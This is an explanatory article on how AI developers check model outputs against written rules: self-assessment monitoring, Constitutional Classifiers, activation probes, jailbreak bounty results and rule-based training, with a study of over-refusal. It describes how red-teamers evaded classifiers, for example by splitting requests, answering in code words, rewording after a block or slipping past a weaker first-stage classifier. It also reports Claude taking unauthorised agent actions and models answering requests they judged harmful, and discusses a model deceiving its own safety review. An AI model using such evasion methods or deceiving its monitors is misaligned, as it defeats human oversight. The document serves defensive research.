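Compared with the ordinary checker, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and caused 23 more needless refusals. Whether that's a good trade depends on what people ask. Real users send far more safe requests than unsafe ones, so the extra refusals would outnumber the prevented harms by much more than two to one, but most everyday requests are less likely to cause a false alarm than XSTest's safe prompts. The researchers tested each checker at only one setting, so it's also unclear how much of the difference comes from using logic and how much from PL-Guard being stricter.

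The clearest advantage of PL-Guard is that a developer can trace its mistakes. In one unsafe prompt, a user asked how to get another person's official record. The model estimated only a 6% chance that the request was harmful, so PL-Guard let the answer through. The logic worked correctly, but the estimate was wrong. The researchers suggest adding facts about whose record it is and whether the user has permission. They also point out that the answer only directed the user to the proper government office, which was arguably safe.

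Adding detail to the rules helped up to a point. The system gave harmful answers to 2% of unsafe prompts when it had 4 facts to check and to 0.5% when it had 16, a difference of three prompts. Using 24 facts brought no further improvement. The researchers wrote these policies by hand with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them manually, so the results don't show how well a model could translate a policy without supervision. A mistake in the translation would affect every later verdict.

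### A model that reviews its own conversation

All the checkers so far have to read the conversation from the beginning. The guarded model has already read it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic takes advantage of this. After each of Claude's answers, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then returns five things:

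- a judgement on whether the user may have asked for something harmful
- the category of harm
- a priority score, which tells reviewers how urgently to look at the conversation
- a note of whether it declined the request
- its reason, in one sentence

The method takes little compute because Claude can reuse work it has already done. For every token it reads, a language model computes a set of numbers that it needs again for each later token, and it keeps them in memory in the KV cache. Suppose a conversation is 20,000 tokens long and a rule set is 3,000. A separate checker has to process all 23,000 tokens. Claude already has the conversation in its cache, so it only has to process the short instruction and write a brief reply.

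According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the check adds less than 2% to computation on real traffic and outputs about ten tokens. The token count presumably excludes the explanatory sentence. Users don't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

Claude doesn't read the full rules during this review. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read them and wrote example assessments, and Anthropic trained Claude to produce similar ones. A second stage of training rewarded Claude for things like naming the right category and giving a priority close to the stronger model's. Self-assessment is therefore closer to a rule-trained classifier than to gpt-oss-safeguard, though Anthropic can still add an exception to the instruction. For example, if the instruction says that a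 customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software, Claude doesn't flag that work but still flags attacks on anything else.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can be wrong. The test doesn't count a harmful conversation as an error if both systems miss it, and it counts a conversation that self-assessment correctly flags as a false positive if the stronger classifier missed it.

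Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of these and about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. Reviewers couldn't usefully read them all, which helps explain the priority score.

Anthropic also looks for accounts with repeated flags. 凤凰网 reports that every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. False flags cluster in certain accounts, such as that of a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day. If they occurred at random, an account with 20 conversations a day would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting three or more in a day.

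Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases are better evidence than the agreement figures that self-assessment adds to the existing checks, but they can't show how much misuse it misses.

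### Whether a checker should be independent of the model

Self-assessment uses the guarded model's full understanding of a conversation, which improves with each new model. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. The model also caught most fraud after Anthropic removed every example of fraud from its training data. A small separate checker may lack the knowledge to do this.

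When a model reviews its own answer, a prompt that misled it while it was answering may also mislead it during the review. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) argues that small moderation models understand less but are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment assumes that asking the model to stop and reflect will end the attacker's influence on it.

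There's some evidence that a model can fail to refuse a harmful request and still judge it correctly. In 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reported that leading models often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than 50%. But the review may be much less reliable when someone has carefully designed a prompt to deceive the model, which is a different problem from the model being inconsistent.

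Anthropic's attempt to use self-assessment for blocking supports this concern. According to 凤凰网, blocking answers in real time on the basis of the review reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the successful attacks would still have worked. The report says this is because an attacker who sees a block can reword the request and try again. Weaknesses shared by the answer and the review could also contribute, and the two figures alone aren't enough to separate the causes. Whatever the cause, the limited reduction explains why Anthropic uses self-assessment to flag conversations afterwards. Attackers then don't learn that the system has flagged their accounts, but they still get the answers.

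A separate checker isn't completely independent either. It reads the same conversation, including any text meant to deceive a checker, and Anthropic builds many of its separate classifiers from Claude models, which may share some of the guarded model's blind spots. But from the start, a separate checker's task is to judge the conversation, and it never has to play along with the user. The developer can also train it on different data and test it separately.

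Independence matters even more when the model being checked may be misbehaving. Self-assessment has caught cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions that users had not authorised. But 凤凰网 points out that a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's arguments can't override, and Anthropic runs it as an additional layer beside its other classifiers.

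## Classifiers trained on examples generated from the rules

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples that a language model writes based on the rules. Anthropic described the system in early 2025 and redesigned it a year later.

Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. An amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, reliable answers about many separate steps, so a trick that works on one question wouldn't be enough.

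### From the rule set to training examples

Anthropic starts with the two lists described earlier, one of harmful content and one of harmless. An ordinary Claude model would refuse to write many of the harmful examples, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer every request. This model writes requests for each category on the lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each request. It still sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals, because the classifier might otherwise learn to treat a polite refusal as harmful content.

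For the pharmacy's rule R3, which forbids any dose for a child under 12, the examples might look like this:

| Request | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| How much cough syrup can my 8-year-old have? | Gives the dose on the package | Violates |
| How much cough syrup can my 8-year-old have? | Says to ask a pharmacist | Does not violate |
| I'm 35. How much of this cough syrup can I take? | Gives the dose on the package | Does not violate |

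The classifier has to learn from many such examples that the child's age matters and the brand of cough syrup doesn't. If the pharmacy changed the age limit to 10, it would have to generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

Next, developers make more examples by changing the wording of existing ones but not their meaning. Anthropic translates them, paraphrases them, changes the developer's standing instructions to the model, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. A parent's question about cough syrup might become a misspelled text message in Polish with the same label. More kinds of rewording, more data and larger models generally helped Anthropic's classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

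A model can also invent attacks on a safeguard to measure and improve it, which is called automated red-teaming. Anthropic gives a model descriptions of known techniques, and the model outlines a whole conversation before writing each message. Many of the first attacks got past the safeguards but no longer produced an answer to the original question. Training on these attacks made the classifiers worse, so Anthropic now keeps only attacks whose answers contain enough of what a helpful-only model would have said.

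Anthropic balances these attacks with about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The two groups together make up less than 2% of the training data in versions that include them. Anthropic left both groups out of one version because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary less clear. All versions are also trained on ordinary harmless text from sources such as contractors, not from users' conversations.

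Training starts from an existing language model. Anthropic got the best results from models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. According to Anthropic, assistant training already teaches a model what to treat as harmful, which may conflict with a narrow rule set. For example, the model may treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

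The classifier for requests receives the conversation inside a fixed prompt that ends with the words "The dialog was", and it learns to complete the sentence with a verdict of harmful or not harmful. The prompt describes the task in a few paragraphs but leaves out the lists of categories, which the classifier learns only from the examples. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag any attempt to teach the guarded model a secret code, whatever the message says.

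*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two request classifiers that another developer, Astroware AI, built with the same method and released for anyone to download. The rule set has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, far more than the 9 to 14 categories typical of earlier open checkers. For every harmful subcategory, Astroware generated matching harmless prompts with the same subject and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, so that the classifiers couldn't succeed by spotting alarming words.

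The smaller HaloGuard model has 0.8 billion parameters and averaged an F1 score of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, ahead of open checkers with up to 27 billion parameters. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Astroware reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. The results suggest that a very small model can learn a detailed rule set, though they don't show how much of the gain came from the detail rather than from having over a million examples. HaloGuard checks only requests, not answers.

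### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The classifier for answers has a harder task because it scores the text after every token and must predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete one will be harmful.

Anthropic produces these scores by adding a small extra layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state after each token into a number. Predicting a verdict in words, as the request classifier does, was slightly more accurate, but the extra layer made it simpler to score an answer as it appeared.

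The training examples have one label for the whole answer, while the classifier needs a score for every prefix (the text up to a given point). Anthropic's first system applied the label to every prefix. If the full answer is harmful and the score for a prefix is *p*, the penalty for that prefix is −log(*p*), which is large when the score is low. If the full answer is harmless, the penalty is −log(1 − *p*). Training tries to reduce the total:

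```
loss = sum of the penalties for all prefixes
       + λ × penalty for predicting the next token badly
```

The second part continues to train the model on ordinary language, which helps prevent it from fitting the training examples too closely. The constant λ sets the weight of this part.

This loss treats the scores as separate predictions, but in use they aren't separate, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose a harmful answer has five parts and the threshold is 0.8:

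| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Running maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The system stops at part 4, so the lower score for part 5 does no harm. The plain loss still gives part 5 a penalty of 0.51, while training on the running maximum (the highest score so far) reduces the penalty to 0.11. For a harmless answer, the running maximum is stricter because one high score counts against every later prefix. This matches how the system works, since a single false alarm ends the answer.

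Anthropic found that the running maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, because each correction affects only the highest-scoring position. It therefore started with the plain scores and gradually changed over:

```
score used in training = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far
```

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

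A classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. Anthropic checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. The researchers cut off each answer where the answer classifier would have stopped it, then used a model to check whether the visible part was already harmful. The model classified it as harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. That is over a third as large as the 3.3% of attempts that the system didn't block at all.

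### Three tests of the first system

Anthropic tested the first system with invited red-teamers, machine-written attacks and a public demonstration. The red-teamers attacked an early prototype, while the machine-written attacks were used on a later version with different rules.

| | Invited red-teamers | Automated test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
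| **Forbidden questions** | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Effort** | At least 3,000 hours (estimated) | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours (estimated) |
| **Effect on ordinary traffic** | About 44% refused | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | Not reported |
| **Result** | No universal jailbreak | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer by counting the key points it shared with answers from an unguarded model. An answer passed if it had at least half as many of these points as a typical unguarded answer.

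None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant passed on six with all of their reports combined.

The grading probably made some of these partial successes look more dangerous than they were. Anthropic found that many high-scoring answers were long and general, or answered a more innocent version of the question. The payment rules may have caused the results to understate the danger, since participants earned the reward for half the detail an unguarded model would give and had little reason to look for more.

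One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count it as a failure of the classifier. That's reasonable for judging the training method, but an attacker would still have benefited from the fault.

More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A threshold that strict makes attacks much easier to resist, and no company could sell a model that refused so often.

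For the automated test, Anthropic trained new classifiers with a much longer list of harmless content. It based them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype used. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Most of this increase probably came from reading requests, since the average conversation in another sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

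The average refusal rate understates how often the classifiers wrongly flag difficult science questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. When Anthropic compared classifiers that caught attacks equally well, the larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes.

The 4.4% success rate may be slightly optimistic, because Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. The machine-written prompts were also fixed, whereas a person would revise a prompt after the classifiers blocked it. Attackers in the first test could adapt, but the system they attacked was unusable, so neither test measured how well a usable system resists attackers who adapt.

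Anthropic applied its improved training method to the prototype's rule set. The new version refused 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and in a sample of the red-teamers' recorded attacks, it stopped more than the prototype had. But the red-teamers had designed those attacks to defeat the prototype, not the new version.

The public demonstration, from 3 to 10 February 2025, gives better evidence of what adaptable attackers could do. Anthropic invited people to try to get detailed answers to eight questions from a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, because it involved giving the model parts of the answer.

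The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could patch a weakness or investigate an account that kept triggering blocks. But real attackers aren't limited to a week. The demonstration shows that the classifiers made a universal jailbreak slow and difficult to find, but not that they prevented one.

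### Reading the answer together with the request

*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes Anthropic's offer of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later reported that red-teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in these classifiers. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got it to answer all eight, and these took an average of 27 hours to find.

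Many attacks exploited the fact that one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through other text, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores the answer together with the whole conversation, a few tokens at a time, as the model writes.

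Anthropic's existing request classifier worked well without special training when it was also given the answer. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as they had under the old arrangement, in which a smaller model classified the answers. They still found one that let them get answers to all eight questions, but it took 100 hours. Using the larger model for answers made the new arrangement cost 50% more to run.

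### Running the expensive check only when needed

To reduce this overhead, Anthropic next built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Only the larger classifier can block an answer.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had studied this arrangement in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they give a simple formula for its cost:

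```
total cost = cost of stage 1 + (share escalated × cost of stage 2)
```

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger second one, and passed it about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, so the best way to save more was to find a cheaper first classifier.

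Cunningham and colleagues also found that a cascade could be slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. When the two classifiers make different mistakes, the first clears some harmless messages that the second would have flagged. They warned that this gain might not hold against an attacker, who needs to fool only the weaker classifier to keep a message away from the stronger one. To reduce this risk, Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the great majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming.

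### Using the guarded model's own activations

Anthropic built a first stage that needs less compute by using the guarded model's own activations, the numbers it computes for each token. These contain much of the information the model has computed about the conversation. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, learned in training, and adds up the results to give a harm score.

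The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. Anthropic gives an example with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

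The score for a single token can jump misleadingly, for example at an alarming word in a harmless sentence, so Anthropic averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. The scores are logits, which are positive when harm is more likely than not and negative when it is less likely. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is (15 × −4 + 8) ÷ 16 = −3.25, which still clearly indicates harmless text. If all sixteen score 2, the average is 2, so consistent moderate scores can raise the average more than one high score does.

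When the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so the system has to store only one number. In training, averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens worked less well.

Anthropic also changed the loss to deal with the problem of having one label for a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes harmful. The older loss would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, halfway between the two labels. The new loss gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

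```
weight of a token = exp(score / τ) ÷ sum of exp(score / τ) over all tokens
```

Anthropic set τ, which controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, to 1. If an early token in a harmful exchange scores −4 and a later one scores 3, the later token gets 99.9% of the weight, so the early token's low score adds almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a token with a mistakenly high score gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. Using both smoothing and weighting worked better than using either alone.

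Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, it stopped more attacks than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as many as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the best results. This worked better than combining the two classifiers, probably because the probe's judgements were less similar to either classifier's than the two classifiers' were to each other.

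Anthropic's January 2026 system uses the probe in both stages. The probe scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a score of 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives it −3, which suggests it is harmless. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × −3 = −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. If the classifier had given 1 instead, the final score would be 1.55, or about 82%. The probe's score counts slightly more than the classifier's in the final decision, and it alone determines which exchanges the classifier sees.

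Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's words much more easily than its internal activations. The evidence for this is still limited, because the 7,000 attacks came from people trying to defeat other systems. Cunningham and colleagues even suggested that probes might do worse when attacked directly, partly because they belong to the model under attack.

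Long conversations may be another weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting cyberattacks, reports that probes trained on short texts fail on long ones. Anthropic shortened the exchanges in its probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, so those tests didn't measure how well its probe handles longer ones.

Later work suggests that a more elaborate probe can outperform a separate language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers adapted Anthropic's weighted loss but labelled each request, action or explanation separately, so that the probe could learn to lower its score when Beam refuses a harmful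 request.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, and the test conversations probably resembled them, which would favour it over a general-purpose model. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks adapted to Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But these attacks weren't adapted to the probe, so this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

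### What it costs to escalate 5.5% of traffic

Anthropic ran the new system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe escalated.

The cost formula shows how much this saves. Anthropic reports costs on a scale where the older pair of classifiers costs 100. The two-stage cascade cost 27.8 on this scale, which was 0.43 of the cost of running its larger classifier on everything. That classifier alone would therefore cost about 27.8 ÷ 0.43 = 64. The new system uses a classifier based on the same model, and its probe costs almost nothing:

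```
0 + 0.055 × 64 = 3.5
```

This matches the figure Anthropic reports. It's about an eighth of the compute the cascade uses and less than a fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses. Nearly all of this compute goes to escalated exchanges, so halving the escalation rate would roughly halve the total, but the probe would then have to dismiss more borderline exchanges by itself.

Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the same check adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computation.

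### Whether the newer systems are harder to break

Anthropic compared four systems by cost, refusals and the number of serious vulnerabilities that red-teamers found. The last column below adds a 95% interval for the true vulnerability rate, calculated from Anthropic's counts.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
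| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The drop in compute is clear, but the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement reported an 87% drop, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 test on 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

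The vulnerability counts are too small to establish that the newest system is harder to break than the oldest, although the observed rates fall steadily and the oldest system's rate is almost four times the newest's. The table gives exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare, independent events. They exclude only true rates that would make a count as high or as low as the observed one very unlikely. For the single vulnerability in the newest system, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 expected vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's observed rate, the expected number would be 3.7, which is well within that range.

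All four intervals overlap, but the rates could still differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. The oldest and newest systems had 14 serious vulnerabilities between them. If both were equally easy to break, the newest would have about three of the 14 on average, given its share of the attempts. It would have one or none about 15% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference.

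The evidence is somewhat stronger for reading requests and answers together, which all three newer systems do. Those three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while the oldest system, which used separate classifiers, had 13 in 695,000. If all four systems had the same true rate, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. The data don't show whether the cascade or the probe made the system harder or easier to break.

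These calculations assume that the tests were equally difficult, which they weren't. The four systems guarded three different models, with Claude Opus 4 used twice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once each. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than they appear from their counts. Vulnerabilities may also not be independent, since someone who finds one can often find a variation on it. In that case, the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals.

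The results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts. Anthropic says experts outside the programme did find some, but needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The newest system had no known universal jailbreak when Anthropic described it in January 2026, but its red-teamers had made only about a third as many attempts.

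## How rule checking compares with trained refusal

Developers also use written rules to train the model whose answers the checker reviews. Constitutional AI did this in 2022 with about ten general principles. Later methods score the model's answers against detailed rules, teach it the text of the rules, or explain the reasons for them. Better training leaves fewer mistakes for a second safety pass to catch, so a checker's value depends on which mistakes remain.

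### Training a model on written rules

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. At OpenAI, some people who ranked answers to messages about self-harm preferred ones that gave a US suicide hotline, which was no use to people in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into narrow yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as whether an answer refuses, complies or criticises the user. A language model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true of an answer. Those estimates then adjust the reward that steers the guarded model's training:

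```
total reward = helpfulness reward
               + sum of (weight × probability) over all propositions
```

The researchers fit the weights so that an answer the rules rank higher scores at least one point more than one they rank lower. In an invented example, a customer asks the pharmacy chatbot to set a personal dose of a prescription medicine. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −3 for complying:

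| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a dose | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Refuses and scolds the customer | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Apologises briefly and refuses | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without the rule-based part, training would favour the answer that sets a dose. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader.

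In a human evaluation, the model trained with rule-based rewards avoided forbidden content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of harmless prompts, for a combined F1 score of 97.1. A model trained on human rankings produced no forbidden content but answered only 84.7% of harmless prompts, so it scored 91.7. The rule-based model's advantage was fewer needless refusals, and a developer worried mainly about weapons might still choose the stricter model. Even a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so this measure doesn't penalise forbidden content heavily.

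With rule-based rewards, the guarded model learns from scores and never reads the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the rules. OpenAI puts the relevant rules in a reasoning model's prompt and records its reasoning and answer. It then removes the rules and trains the model on the remaining prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a further stage, a separate model that can read the rules helps score the answers.

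OpenAI used this method for o1, an early reasoning model. When a user disguised a request with a simple letter-substitution code, o1 decoded it, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. OpenAI reports that o1 avoided harmful answers better than earlier models and refused fewer harmless prompts. The method resembles a rule-reading checker built into the model it guards, except that OpenAI has to retrain the model when the rules change.

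Both methods still left the model to decide mainly whether to comply or refuse, and that decision could depend on wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance in two ways. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which scores the content of the answer:

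```
reward = helpfulness × safety
```

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot could give three answers to the same customer:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a dose | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
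| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Explains what affects the dose and suggests questions for a pharmacist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, as it could if the scores were added and the weights were too small.

OpenAI also changed the rules behind the safety score. Its older policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user wanted advice or instructions, while the newer one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may describe well-known methods of car theft in general terms, but it should refuse to give even general information to someone who says they intend to do harm.

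Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, so the main gain was in helpfulness. Safe-completion training may also make unsafe answers less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

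Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies mostly on reasons rather than rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a narrow rule can change more than the behaviour it describes. A model required to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training conversations and suitable answers, and to rank possible answers.

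Under the constitution, Claude should also treat each answer as a policy for everyone who might ask the same question. If 1,000 people asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, Claude should probably answer, because most would be curious or concerned about safety and the information is easy to find. It should refuse some tasks even if only one person in a million would cause harm. A developer makes much the same trade-off when setting a checker's threshold. Anthropic's announcement reports no measured comparison with the older list of principles, so there is little public evidence on whether giving reasons works better.

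### The two safeguards side by side

| | Trained refusal | Second safety pass |
|---|---|---|
| **What it reads** | The conversation and the model's own reasoning | The request, the answer or both; later checks can also compare conversations |
| **When it acts** | Before or during the answer | Before, during or after the answer |
| **How developers change it** | Train the guarded model again | Edit the rules or retrain a separate classifier |
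| **Running cost** | Little beyond any extra reasoning | About 1% to 24% more computation in Anthropic's systems |
| **Explanations** | The model can explain its refusal | Rule-reading checkers can give reasons; most classifiers give only a score |
| **Partial answers** | The model can answer the safe part | The system usually blocks or reroutes the whole answer |
| **If users run the weights** | Present at first, but easy to remove | Users can leave it out |

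A checker that judges answers has an advantage when a harmful request is worded innocently. In the fireworks example, o3 answered because the request was worded neutrally, but a checker could still have seen the technical details in its answer. Safe-completion training reduces this advantage by teaching the model to consider its answer as well as the request, though the same network still writes and judges the answer.

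Retraining the guarded model is also riskier than changing a checker. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on their human safety data, it refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. The data contained too few examples of bad refusals for the model to learn that refusing could be a mistake, so they had to correct the data and train again. A badly trained checker can be just as strict, but the developer can withdraw it without withdrawing the model. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August 2026, two months after launch, by updating the safeguards around the model.

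Trained behaviour has a clear advantage when part of a request is acceptable. GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks specifications but pointed the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A classifier that only scores text can't write such an answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which studies ways to steer a model towards constructive refusals, notes a wider shift in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Askell and Carlsmith don't require Claude to give its reasons for declining, but they want it to be open about what it leaves out instead of quietly giving a worse answer.

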